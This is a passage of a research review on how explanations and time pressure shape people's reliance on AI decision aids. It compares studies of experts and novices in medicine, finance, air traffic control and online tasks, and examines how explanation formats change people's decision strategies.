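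### When the explanation is a paragraph

In the alien experiment, everyone who received advice also received a reason for it, so the experiment cannot show whether the reason helped. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, varied both the explanation and the time pressure. They asked 302 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with advice that was right half the time.

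One group saw only the advice. Another also saw the words in the review that had influenced the system, and a third saw an explanation in sentences, written by ChatGPT. For some reviews, people earned a 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

Overall, people were most accurate with written explanations, but the time limit also hurt their performance most when they had these. They became significantly less likely both to switch to correct advice and to keep a correct answer when the advice was wrong. Both measures fell less with highlighted words.

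The length of the reviews is a plausible reason. They ran from 45 to 120 words, and someone who reads four words a second needs half a minute for the longest ones before starting on an explanation. But people with the time limit spent only about 20 seconds on each review and left some of their time unused. Haduong and Smith attribute the worse decisions to rushing.

The written explanations also differed from the highlighted words in more than length. ChatGPT wrote them to justify whatever answer the system had given, and could have defended the opposite answer just as fluently. Readers need time to recognize when such an argument is misleading. A significant drop with one kind of explanation and a smaller drop with another also does not rule out that the difference between the drops is due to chance.

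### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Few experiments put professionals under a real deadline. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 people who worked in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a system's estimate. Half the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

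| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with the system | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the system (0 = ignored it, 1 = adopted its estimate) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Right answers overturned by wrong advice | 7% | 7% |

In the last row, an estimate counts as right if it falls on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold for one kind of genetic test.

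The countdown seems to have done less harm when pathologists had the system's help, but that interaction was not significant (p = 0.46). Pathologists did rely on the system significantly more under the countdown, which may have been sensible, since their own hurried estimates were less accurate and the system's estimates were unchanged.

Pathologists did not abandon correct estimates more often under time pressure. When they did abandon one, their new estimate was off by 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but there were only 19 such cases in each condition. Some of the changes might have happened without any advice, because two estimates of the same image made two weeks apart often differ.

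*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a 2024 paper on pathologists, reports almost the same reliance figures, 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. It also has the same number of assessments and seems to analyse the same experiment, so it adds little independent support.

The pathologists always saw the system's explanations, given as typical examples and as marks on the cells it had detected. Like the study with the aliens, this one therefore can't show whether the explanations helped or whether the estimate alone would have done as well. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that time pressure in a real laboratory usually comes from the number of cases, not from a countdown.

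In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, late recommendations rarely changed clinicians' answers. This is consistent with the idea that people in a hurry tend to stick with whichever answer came first, though the researchers did not vary the deadline. Military evidence is at an earlier stage. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army tool for generating and evaluating courses of action when time is short. Commanders could use the tool to explore projected outcomes during a live operation, but Corbett describes the research as ongoing and its findings as preliminary.

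### Explanation length and timing

The case for short explanations is reasonable but indirect. The vehicle displays, which used bars and borders, kept their benefit at 12 seconds. A label showing low confidence helped people reject wrong predictions, while a time limit hurt paragraphs of generated text the most. But these explanations differed in content as well as length. The maze experiments compared a highlighted path with written directions containing the same information, and researchers could repeat that comparison with limits of 25 and 12 seconds.

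The best time to show advice depends on how well the person would do without it. In the alien experiment, hurried people scored 51 percent alone, while following every recommendation from the system would have scored 70 percent. Relying on it more therefore did little harm, even though they followed more bad advice. A physician who is right 80 percent of the time in the seconds available would become less accurate by relying on the same system. She should probably see its advice after she has an answer, but she may need it at once if she does not recognise the situation.

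The results fit none of the four predictions completely. Long explanations lost the most usefulness under time pressure, as expected if people use explanations to check recommendations. But a display that saved time apparently helped people in a hurry no more than it helped people with more time. That steady benefit fits the argument for showing cues at a glance, although the students in the related vehicle experiments had learned the task that day and had few patterns to recognise.

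Hurried people followed more bad advice when they saw it first, which is consistent with both of the more pessimistic views. In the vehicle experiments, greater transparency did not make students accept more wrong advice, which is some reason to think the recommendation contributes more to the problem than the explanation does. But removing the recommendation would have a drawback too. In the alien experiment, the timers lowered scores by 15 points among people working without advice and by only three among those who had it.

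## Do experts use explanations differently from novices?

Most of the experiments on time pressure tested students or people recruited online, whereas the recognition-primed decision model describes how experts decide. Experts may need an explanation less because they already have an answer, but they may also get more out of one because they can tell when a reason makes no sense.

Most comparisons of experts with novices are small because experts are scarce. Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues (2019), in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI*, collected usable data from 529 people online, paying each $3 for about half an hour. Nah and Benbasat (2004), in *Knowledge-based Support in a Group Decision Making Context*, approached several financial institutions and found 18 experienced loan analysts. Researchers also use "novice" for different kinds of people, from medical students to accountants a few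 grades below partner.

### Which explanations professionals open

Some of the most useful evidence comes from older research on knowledge-based systems, which are programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists, often as explicit rules. In *The Differential Use And Effect Of Knowledge-Based System Explanations*, Arnold, Clark and colleagues (2006) gave 146 insolvency professionals a working system of this kind. They treated the 64 partners and managers as experts and the 82 senior and staff-level accountants as novices.

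The system offered feedforward explanations while the user was entering information and feedback explanations after it made a recommendation. Feedforward explanations described in general how the cues related to one another. For the trauma physician, a feedforward explanation might be that free fluid in the abdomen usually means bleeding, while a feedback explanation would cover why the system recommended blood for this patient.

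Novices used more feedforward explanations than experts, who were more likely to use feedback explanations. Novices also looked up more facts and definitions, while experts looked up more about procedure. This makes sense if experts already know what the cues mean and mainly want to know how the machine reached its answer.

On the effort-accuracy account, experts should read explanations mostly when they disagree with the system. Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996) proposed in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* that whether people look for an explanation depends on their expertise, the type of explanation available, and whether they agree with the system. This makes another of Arnold and colleagues' results harder to interpret. The more experts used feedback explanations, the more closely they followed the system's recommendation. The explanations may have persuaded them,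 but people who choose to read explanations may also differ in other ways from those who don't. An expert who was already inclined to agree might have opened several explanations to make sure.

There is firmer evidence that people were more likely to follow the recommendations when any explanation was available, though that doesn't mean they made better decisions.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared three types of explanation with 20 practising auditors. These are the three types, with invented examples for the motorcyclist:

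| Type | What it gives | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace | The steps from the data to the conclusion | Low pressure and free fluid, so probable bleeding, so transfuse. |
| Justification | The reason a step is sound | Blood lost into the abdomen lowers the pressure, and transfusion replaces it. |
| Strategy | The overall plan for solving the problem | Look for life-threatening bleeding first, then for other causes. |

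In Ye and Johnson's experiment with 20 auditors, explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed the auditors' attitudes most. Ye and Johnson expected the same in other fields where decisions are important and hard to verify. A persuasive explanation can also do the most harm in those fields, because a professional who finds the reasoning convincing has few other ways to check the advice. The experiment included only auditors, so it can't show whether novices would have responded differently.

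### Loan analysts who were hard to move

Nah and Benbasat compared 18 loan analysts, who averaged 13 years of relevant experience, with 27 students who had studied accounting. Everyone rated six aspects of a company's finances from 1 to 10, first alone and then in groups of three using a knowledge-based system. The researchers had built the system from the reasoning of six senior analysts. It presented analyses and explanations, but the group decided the ratings.

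| | Loan analysts | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from the senior analysts' ratings after using the system | 6.8 points | 4.9 points |
| Movement towards those ratings | 1.7 points | 4.3 points |
| Rating of the system's usefulness | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The students moved much further towards the system's conclusions than the analysts did, and found the system more useful. Nah and Benbasat attribute the analysts' resistance partly to ego, since people with a professional reputation tend to defend their first opinion. That may be true, but at least one analyst had a good argument. According to the system's analysis, the company was accepting lower sales relative to its assets in exchange for higher profit margins. The analyst replied that the company could have both low sales and high margins without one explaining the other, and that the low sales might just be due to bad management.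 A student would probably have found this harder to spot.

It is not clear that the analysts were right to resist. Before they used the system, their ratings were no closer to the senior analysts' ratings than the students' were. Either 13 years of experience had not helped them with this case, or agreement with six other analysts is a poor measure of accuracy. Everyone had access to explanations, so the experiment shows how experts and students responded to the whole system but can't isolate the effect of its explanations.

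In the two studies of knowledge-based systems, Nah and Benbasat found that experts resisted the system more than novices did, while Arnold and colleagues found that experts who read more of the system's reasons followed it more than experts who read less. These findings could both hold, because experts may be harder to persuade than novices in general but still follow the system more when they read a good reason.

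### Intensive care doctors

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of specialists using a modern system. In it, 86 intensive care doctors (31 senior, 42 intermediate and 13 junior) each prescribed for 16 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For each patient, they chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

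Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each. In one, the doctor saw only the case. In the others, the screen also showed what other doctors had prescribed, an AI system's recommended doses, or those doses with a simple explanation of which features had mattered most. For each patient, the researchers then measured how far these prescriptions differed from those of doctors who had seen only the case.

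| Added to the case | Average difference in fluid | Average difference in vasopressor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml an hour | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation | 90 ml an hour | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 ml an hour | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

These averages ignore direction, so chance alone would produce some difference. The shifts were statistically significant with AI advice but not with other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation to the recommendation had no noticeable further effect, and doctors took about 80 seconds per patient in every condition.

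Nagendran and colleagues suggest several reasons. The recommendation alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. Doctors making one demanding decision after another may also have settled early on a rule of thumb about whether to use the explanation. Some doctors said the features it listed made no physiological sense. Such an explanation could describe the model accurately and still fail to convince a doctor who knows how sepsis works.

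Years of experience had no clear link with how closely doctors followed the AI. The correlation was essentially zero for fluid, and for vasopressor, more experienced doctors stayed slightly closer to the recommended dose (r = −0.086, p = 0.047). Nagendran and colleagues call the vasopressor result non-significant, although its p-value is just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Either way, a correlation of that size accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. It would also be far from significant with one data point per doctor, so the analysis seems to have counted each doctor's prescriptions as if they came from different people.

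This is good evidence that seniority makes little difference to how closely intensive care doctors follow a recommendation. It is weaker evidence about explanations, because the analysis tested how experience related to following the AI, not whether an explanation influenced junior doctors more than senior ones. A doctor who would have chosen the AI's dose anyway also counts as having followed it. And since nobody knows the best dose for these patients, the study can't show whether anyone prescribed better.

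Expertise may matter more when a task has a right answer. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier chest X-ray study in which explanations improved accuracy among doctors who were not specialists in the task, but not among specialists. They also cite a radiology study in which specialists were considerably better than others at rejecting poor advice, though it still sometimes influenced them.

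### Two small studies with opposite results

*Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) reported that only novices tended to over-rely on a system for diagnosing children's forearm fractures. The study tested 11 physicians and 10 medical students with two versions of the system. One recommended a diagnosis and treatment and gave reasons. The other let people try out several hypotheses and gave feedback on each, much as Miller proposes. The system was wrong about the treatment in three of the 12 cases.

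The novices over-relied on the version without a single recommendation. If the finding is right, it limits the case for presenting evidence without advice. A student who can't judge the evidence may take the system's feedback as an answer, while a physician can use it to test her own idea.

But the finding is very uncertain. None of the differences between experts and novices was statistically significant (p = 0.21 for accuracy in the cases with wrong advice). De Vries and colleagues rely instead on the size of the difference, which was medium (0.57 standard deviations). They would have needed about 50 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference that large. The paper also contradicts itself about what a positive score means. Its text implies that novices did worse without a single recommendation, but the note under its results implies the opposite.

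Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, found a trend in the other direction, with more experienced clinicians tending to agree more with a system's predictions. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, each reviewed ten real patients with COVID-19. For each patient, they saw a prediction of whether the person needed a hospital bed and three kinds of explanation, and said whether they agreed. Overall, they agreed 86 percent of the time.

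The researchers deliberately chose cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they must also have agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, or 72 percent. Some of this agreement may have been reasonable use of a second opinion rather than serious misuse of the model. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had actually done during the pandemic, and two clinicians who thought aloud seemed to find many of these cases borderline.

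The study has no novices. All ten clinicians were experienced, and the researchers divided them into two groups at ten years of experience. The study also has no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations caused the high agreement. The results show that experience doesn't guarantee scepticism, but ten people are too few to establish that experience reduces it. The trend was also much weaker among the five emergency physicians than among the five infectious disease specialists.

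### What controllers' brain activity showed

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, measured effort more directly by recording the brain activity of 11 expert controllers, with an average of 15 years' operational experience, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed ways to keep aircraft apart. One condition showed only the proposed routes and instructions. The other added a heatmap that marked in green where each aircraft could safely go and in red where it would come too close to another.

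The researchers estimated mental workload from scalp electrodes. They divided the strength of one brain rhythm at the front of the head, which tends to rise with effort, by the strength of another towards the back, which tends to fall with effort. Workload by this measure was lower with the heatmap (p = 0.034), and there was no sign that the reduction differed between experts and students (p = 0.94).

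In interviews, however, the experts preferred the plain solution. They worried that the heatmap would clutter the display and hide critical information, and they thought it was better suited to training and planning than to live traffic. Students generally preferred the heatmap. Experts also complained that the algorithm missed some of their own strategies, such as sharing the delay among several flights. This complaint recalls the research on strategic conformance.

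Lower workload can mean either that a display made the problem easier to understand or that people thought about it less. The experiment did not report whether controllers made better decisions, so it does not establish that the heatmap helped the experts without their noticing. The experts might also be right about clutter in heavy traffic, even if the heatmap was easy to use in a short simulation. With 21 people, the study could have missed a sizeable difference between the groups, so it shows only that the heatmap did not obviously burden the experts.

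### What senior and junior clinicians say they want

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses in Australian intensive care. Seven had more than 20 years' experience, four had 10 to 20, and three had less than 10. The interviews were about a tool that warns when a patient is likely to deteriorate and lists the three main factors behind each warning.

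Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff would benefit more from detailed explanations, partly as a way to learn, while senior staff would use the tool mainly to confirm their own view and would look at its reasons when it surprised them. A senior nurse said of junior staff that "they're the ones who need the explanations more so than the senior people". But only two of the 14 participants said that experience affects the need for explanations. Six mentioned the complexity of the patient or the decision instead. A senior doctor added that such tools could help senior colleagues who can't always be at the bedside. Such a colleague has the expertise but lacks the cues from being with the patient, and might want more explanation than a junior nurse who is there.

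The clinicians agreed more widely on other points. Twelve said they trust a tool more when it matches their own thinking. Ten wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in blood pressure, and seven wanted explanations to be short and optional. When Rahman and colleagues showed them two different sets of reasons for the same correct warning, most were not troubled, as long as the warning was accurate.

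These preferences match what professionals choose to read better than they match what changes their decisions. The experts in Arnold and colleagues' study did look at explanations after the recommendation, as senior clinicians say they would. But in Nagendran and colleagues' study, doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice. Senior doctors rated the explanations 1.97 out of five and other doctors rated them 2.22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

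In *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), US intelligence professionals counted cars in blurry satellite images with help from an AI system. Some saw only the system's answer, while others saw the answers of six models and a table of statistics showing how well each model fitted the data. Those who saw the table counted more accurately and said they had relied on the AI more, but their counts were no closer to the AI's.

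Hood had set up the AI's answers to be right on average but unreliable for any one image. The professionals therefore probably didn't gain accuracy by copying the AI, and the table may have made them examine the images more carefully. The table was an odd sort of explanation, since it didn't show which cars the system had counted, but the result shows how an explanation could improve a professional's work without making the advice more persuasive. A study that measured only agreement would not detect such an improvement.

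None of the clinicians Rahman and colleagues interviewed had used an AI-driven tool at work, so they were predicting what they would want. Their answers are useful for designing a screen that people will be willing to try, but they are poor evidence that senior staff can do without explanations.

### Expertise is not familiarity with AI

A doctor can know a great deal about sepsis and very little about machine learning. Domain expertise helps her notice that a recommendation doesn't fit the patient, while familiarity with AI helps her guess when a system is likely to fail and interpret its explanation. For example, a doctor familiar with AI may know that a feature weight describes the model and doesn't show that the feature caused the illness.

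In Bergomi and colleagues' study, the three clinicians who reported some familiarity with AI agreed with 70 to 80 percent of its predictions. The other seven must have averaged about 90 percent. The two sceptical clinicians each agreed 90 percent of the time, so familiarity with AI may protect people from over-relying on it better than scepticism does.

If experience and familiarity with AI go together differently in different hospitals, studies can reach opposite conclusions even when people behave the same way everywhere. Suppose clinicians accept wrong advice at these invented rates:

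| | Unfamiliar with AI | Familiar with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Junior | 80% | 50% |
| Senior | 70% | 40% |

Seniority lowers misuse by ten percentage points in both columns. In the first hospital, half of the juniors and half of the seniors are familiar with AI. Juniors there accept 65 percent of wrong advice and seniors accept 55 percent, so researchers report that expertise protects against misuse.

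In the second hospital, 80 percent of the juniors but only 20 percent of the seniors are familiar with AI. The juniors now accept 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 50 = 56 percent of wrong advice, and the seniors accept 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 percent. Researchers there report that experience makes people more gullible, although every senior is less likely to accept wrong advice than a junior with the same familiarity.

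Differences in familiarity with AI could explain part of the disagreement between studies, but probably not all of it. In Pavia, the link between experience and agreement also appeared among the seven clinicians who were unfamiliar with AI. With so few people, that could be chance, or experience may really have made them readier to agree. Familiarity could also have the opposite effect in a hospital where the system is very reliable, because people who have used it for a year would have good reason to trust it.

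People can also misjudge their own expertise. Schaffer and colleagues asked their online participants how familiar they were with games of trust, trained them in one, and then tested their knowledge of it. People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test. They also said they trusted the computer adviser more, but they followed its advice less.

Explanations changed behaviour only in the quarter of people who claimed the least familiarity with the game, raising the share of advice they followed from about 30 to 40 percent. But self-reported familiarity was a poor measure of expertise, since many people who claimed more of it knew less about the game than the others did. Researchers who relied on it would wrongly take this result as evidence that explanations don't influence experts. The test of people's knowledge was also limited, because it measured what they had learned in about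 11 minutes of training rather than years of practice.

Hood showed that people can be made to feel like experts in minutes. In experiments, online participants received tips for a quiz about film production, but only some got tips that helped them pass. Those who did well came to see themselves as more expert, though the tips were useless for the decisions that followed. When the system's advice varied and its format changed after practice, participants who felt less expert accepted more of the advice. Confidence alone can therefore produce an apparent difference between experts and novices.

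A better study would measure people's skill on cases with known answers, ask separately about their experience with AI, and give them right and wrong advice with and without explanations. It would need far more experts than most researchers can recruit, because comparing the effect of explanations between groups takes a larger sample than measuring the effect itself. A more practical alternative is to test the same experienced doctors when a system first arrives and again after six months. Their medical skill would hardly change in that time, so any change in how they used the explanations would more likely come from familiarity with the system.

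## Do explanations change the strategy or only the answer?

A doctor who starts accepting more advice may still be deciding the same way as before. The trauma physician could order blood because she recognises a bleeding patient, because she finds nothing wrong with the idea, or because she has compared all her options. In each case she would count as accepting "Transfuse now", and as right if the motorcyclist is bleeding. Acceptance and accuracy therefore can't show which strategy she used.

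### Traces that strategies leave

Researchers can look instead at what she does before she answers.

| | Recognition | Satisficing | Full comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks first at | The patient's skin and pulse | Readings that could rule blood out | The same attributes for every option |
| Options considered | Usually one | One, unless it fails | All |
| Time | Seconds | Longer | Longest |
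| Might say | "He's bleeding." | "I see no reason not to." | "Plasma would help too, but we have less of it." |
| If the skin is unexpectedly warm | Notices that something doesn't fit | Notices if skin is among the things she checks | Notices if it changes the ranking |

None of these traces is enough by itself to show which strategy an expert used. Someone who accepts advice without reading anything also considers one option and answers within seconds, so a quick answer could reflect skilled recognition or no thought at all. A record of what the expert looked at before the advice appeared would help to distinguish the two.

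Slow answers are hard to interpret. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation* found that people took longer to reject a reliable AI partner's advice than to accept it, and interprets this as more deliberate thinking. But people may have rejected advice mostly on hard cases, which take longer anyway.

Decision times are more useful when they reveal distinct groups that an overall average would hide. In *Is it auto or manual*, people judged moving dots with help from an algorithm that was right 70 percent of the time. One group quickly agreed with the algorithm, as if its recommendation were a better guess than their own. Another group took longer and tried to combine the recommendation with what they saw.

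Eye tracking shows the order in which people look at information, but they may look at a reading without using it. Vachon and Tremblay caution in *What Eye Tracking Can Reveal about Dynamic Decision-Making* that eye movements may reflect little more than taking in what is on the screen. Spoken reasoning can be unreliable because people may not know how they decided, a weakness that critics also found in the fire commander interviews.

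Planted errors can separate strategies by acceptance alone, if researchers choose the errors carefully. In the earlier example with three vehicles, C had the best weighted total, A had the worst total but scored at least 5 on everything, and B had too little fuel. An operator's response to each recommendation depends on how she checks it:

| Recommended vehicle | Accepts unread | Satisfices | Compares all three |
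| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C (the best) | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| A (good enough, but not the best) | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| B (too little fuel) | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Suppose the system recommends the best vehicle in 90 of 100 missions and makes five errors of each kind. The three operators would accept 100, 95 and 90 percent of its recommendations. Because these rates are so close, the operators would be easier to tell apart by their responses to the ten errors.

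Recognition is harder to detect this way because the answer depends on what the operator recognises. If she thinks the boat is a smuggler trying to escape, she may think of B, the fastest vehicle, before she reads any scores. Researchers could change the story, keep the scores the same, and see whether her answer changes. An operator who compares all three vehicles might also change her answer, by giving speed more weight, but she would still have to read the other scores.

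### Highway engineers and three displays

A display can change how experts think even when the question stays the same. In *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), Hammond, Hamm and colleagues asked 21 highway engineers to judge 40 rural roads in Colorado for beauty, safety and traffic capacity. They published a journal version in 1987 as *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition*.

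The engineers judged each quality first from film strips of the roads, then from bar graphs of eight to ten features, such as lane width, and finally by writing a formula to calculate it. The researchers expected film strips to encourage intuition, because the engineers had to take in many overlapping cues by eye. They expected formulas to encourage analysis and bar graphs to fall in between.

To test this, they placed each engineer's thinking on a scale from intuition to analysis. They did not ask him which he had used, but combined four measures with equal weight:

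| Measure | Sign of intuition | Sign of analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | He weighs the same features differently from road to road | He applies the same weights every time |
| Way of combining features | A weighted sum describes his judgments well | A more complicated formula describes them better |
| Pattern of errors | Many moderate errors | Mostly tiny errors, with a few huge ones |
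| Confidence | More in his answers | More in his method |

They also scored the nine combinations of task and display by how much analysis each should encourage. For 19 of the 21 engineers, the two scores rose together, with an average correlation of 0.51. The display mattered even when the engineers were judging the same quality. For beauty, 17 of them had at least two of the three pairs of displays in the expected order, compared with the 10 or 11 expected by chance.

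The study's design accounts for part of this shift. For formulas, the researchers measured consistency by comparing the formula an engineer wrote with the one he had meant to write, so anyone who made no slips scored perfectly. Engineers told to write a formula were also, in effect, told to analyse. Everyone worked through the displays in the same order, at least a week apart, so practice may also have contributed.

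The engineers' times also show why speed is a poor sign of intuition. They took an average of 64 seconds per road with film strips, which contained about 100 pictures each, and only 19 seconds with bar graphs, which were meant to encourage more analysis.

More analysis did not always make the engineers more accurate. When they judged capacity, 11 of 20 did better with film strips or bar graphs than with their own formulas. This is weaker evidence for intuition than it sounds, because if all three displays had been equally good, about 13 engineers would have done better with at least one of the other two by chance.

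But formulas sometimes failed badly. One engineer meant to give the least important safety features a weight of 0.08 and wrote 0.8 instead. His average error was 44 on a scale he had intended to run from 0 to 32.

Hammond and colleagues also predicted that engineers would be most accurate when their way of thinking suited the task. They found some overall support for this, but 18 of the 21 engineers judged beauty most accurately with a formula, even though judging beauty was supposed to be the most intuitive task. Most of their formulas added up the features, which is roughly what people seemed to do by eye, but the formulas did it the same way every time.

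A list of weighted features might similarly encourage the trauma physician to add up points, while a trace of falling blood pressure might help her recognise a pattern. The engineers had no recommendation to accept, so the study can't show whether a display has the same effect when the answer is already on the screen. A single score for a whole task can also miss changes along the way. A physician might recognise bleeding at once and then carefully calculate how much blood to order. Hamm (1985) examined such shifts in *Moment by Moment Variation*.

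### Maximisers and satisficers choosing hotels

Jugovac, Nunes and Jannach (2018), in *Investigating the Decision-Making Behavior of Maximizers and Satisficers*, tested whether people with different decision styles search differently when given recommendations. Maximisers, unlike satisficers, tend to look for the best option. The researchers analysed data from 90 people, who each chose hotels for three fictional travellers from a ranked list.

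The list showed ten hotels at first and up to 40 on request. People could also open one of three kinds of information about a hotel: other guests' ratings, its pros and cons compared with other hotels, or the ratings from similar users that led to the recommendation. A questionnaire at the end divided them into maximisers and satisficers.

| Average per choice | Satisficers | Maximisers |
| --- | --- | --- |
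| Time | 5.6 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Requests for hotel details | 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Requests for the added information | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| Position of the chosen hotel in the list | 6.3 | 6.0 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the kind of added information made no significant difference to behaviour either. People found pros and cons the most useful, but did not open them significantly more often than the other kinds.

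Jugovac and colleagues suggest that recommendations may make maximisers behave more like satisficers. A maximiser who trusts the ranking has little reason to look far down the list. But everyone in the study received recommendations, so there was no comparison group to test whether these maximisers would have searched more without them. The questionnaire measured how people usually make decisions, which may differ from how they chose these hotels.

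The researchers also excluded anyone who finished a choice in under a minute, to remove careless participants, but this may have removed some of the most decisive satisficers too. They had no eye tracking, so they could not tell whether someone who chose the sixth hotel had compared six hotels or 40. The study is reasonable evidence that a questionnaire about decision style won't predict how people use a ranked list, but it provides little evidence about whether the added information changed their strategy.

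### What people said when they overruled a system

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) studied the decision process more directly by asking 26 participants to think aloud. The participants were mostly experienced with machine learning but were not experts in the tasks. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed someone's profession from a biography.

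All participants first judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same cases with an AI system's prediction, which was wrong in six cases. For half the cases they also saw feature weights, and for the rest they saw two similar cases, each with the system's prediction and the true answer.

The recordings revealed three routes to rejecting the system's prediction:

- People had a strong idea of the answer. One participant knew that truck drivers can earn good money and decided to ignore the prediction.
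- They disagreed with how the system had used a feature, for instance because it gave too little weight to age.
- They saw signs that the system was unreliable, such as wrong predictions for both similar cases.

When people had a strong idea that matched the prediction, they sometimes answered without reading the explanation. When they were unsure, they studied it more closely and tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong. The people who study an explanation most closely can therefore be the least able to judge it.

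Feature weights seemed to interfere with people's own way of reading a case. In the biographies, the weights appeared as coloured highlights, and one participant described scanning the pink and blue words instead of reading more. Others fixated on whether a weight was the right size, and a few rejected correct predictions because of it.

| | Alone | With feature weights | With similar cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
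| Income, correct answers | 61% | 61% | 71% |
| Profession, correct answers | 60% | 64% | 71% |

The harm from feature weights came when the system was wrong. On their own, people had answered 31 of 78 such cases correctly, but after seeing the prediction and the weights, they got only 16 of the same cases right. When the explanation showed similar cases instead of weights, the number of correct answers fell only from 38 to 34.

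The similar cases seem to have protected people from the system's errors mostly when the system had been wrong about both of them. People then answered correctly 20 times out of 23, compared with 14 out of 55 when the system was wrong about the case but right about at least one similar case. Some people reasoned about how alike the cases were, but many may have used them mainly to judge how reliable the system was. An accurate confidence figure might have given them much the same warning in less time.

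This is the most direct evidence that different explanations lead people to reason differently, but it has important gaps. Chen and colleagues had no condition with the prediction alone, so they can't separate the effect of feature weights from the effect of the prediction. Participants thought aloud only when they had the system's help, so there is no record of how they reasoned without it. Talking may also have made them think harder than usual, and they weren't under time pressure.

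The best evidence on how experts reach their decisions concerns recommendations more than explanations. In the flight-planning experiment by Layton and colleagues, access to a computer's recommended route changed how pilots searched, but the researchers did not vary the reasons given for it.

### Models that include the advice

A model can predict a person's answer well without identifying the strategy behind it. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) points out that earlier models could be adapted to many forms of AI assistance but were black boxes, which made it hard to tell how people were thinking. Its own model, like some other newer ones, treats the recommendation as part of the decision, and it predicts how different forms of assistance affect what people decide.

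Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022), in *Automated decision aids*, used a computational model to study the strategy itself. They examined how much people in an air traffic task used an aid as an advisor, and how much the aid triggered their responses more directly. People can accept the same recommendation either way.

*Automation reliability and decision strategy* (2018) models a person who searches for information step by step and must decide how best to use a machine's output. Its main prediction is that people should change strategy when the reliability of the information changes. A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the physician starts with no idea whether the motorcyclist is bleeding and will act when the odds of bleeding reach 10 to 1. Each reading that points to bleeding triples the odds.

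| How often the advice is right | Odds after reading it | Further readings she needs | Final odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | None | 19 to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | One | 12 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | Two | 13.5 to 1 |

She would look like someone who accepts advice unread when using the most reliable system and like a careful checker when using the least reliable, although her rule for stopping is the same. Researchers who compare explanations therefore need to keep people's beliefs about the system's reliability constant, or they may mistake a change in trust for an effect of the explanation. The modelling shows that adapting makes sense, but it does not show that people adapt.

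*A cognitive model of how people make decisions through interaction* simulates a person who must decide whether to block a credit card and can see only part of the screen clearly at a time. The model learns eye movements that suit how the screen presents the data. If people learn in the same way, a new layout should change what they look at even when the information stays the same.

### How people reason with rules and weights

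Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights*, developed CoXAM, which covers explanations in more detail than the other models. They first listened to 24 students reason aloud about an AI system that classified wines or mushrooms. The students saw an explanation, either a weight for each feature or a decision tree, and predicted the system's output or tried to change it by altering one feature.

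Students used seven strategies, three for predicting the output and four for changing it. Some predicted the output from weights by doing rough arithmetic, while others avoided arithmetic and formed an impression of which features were high and which way each one pushed the output. With a decision tree, they followed the branches. To change the output, they worked backwards from the total, worked backwards from their impression, moved a feature across a threshold in the tree, or repeated a change they had made before.

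CoXAM chooses among strategies by weighing accuracy against time:

Value of a strategy = chance of being right − cost of a second × expected seconds

In one condition with wine, the model predicted that following the tree would take 9.1 seconds and forming an impression from the weights would take 11.1. If following the tree were right 70 percent of the time and the impression 72 percent, the impression would add two percentage points of accuracy for two extra seconds. It would be worth using only if saving a second mattered less than gaining one percentage point of accuracy. In the study, the model mostly followed the tree, although the impression was slightly more accurate.

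This resembles effort-accuracy theory, but CoXAM also includes memory. In CoXAM, facts are easier to recall if they have been used often or recently, so a strategy that works with the explanation on the screen may fail without it. Rawshan and colleagues tested 340 people online. Those who had learned the mushroom tree predicted the system's output correctly 79 percent of the time with the tree on the screen and 64 percent without it. Hiding the weights did not significantly change accuracy for people who had learned them.

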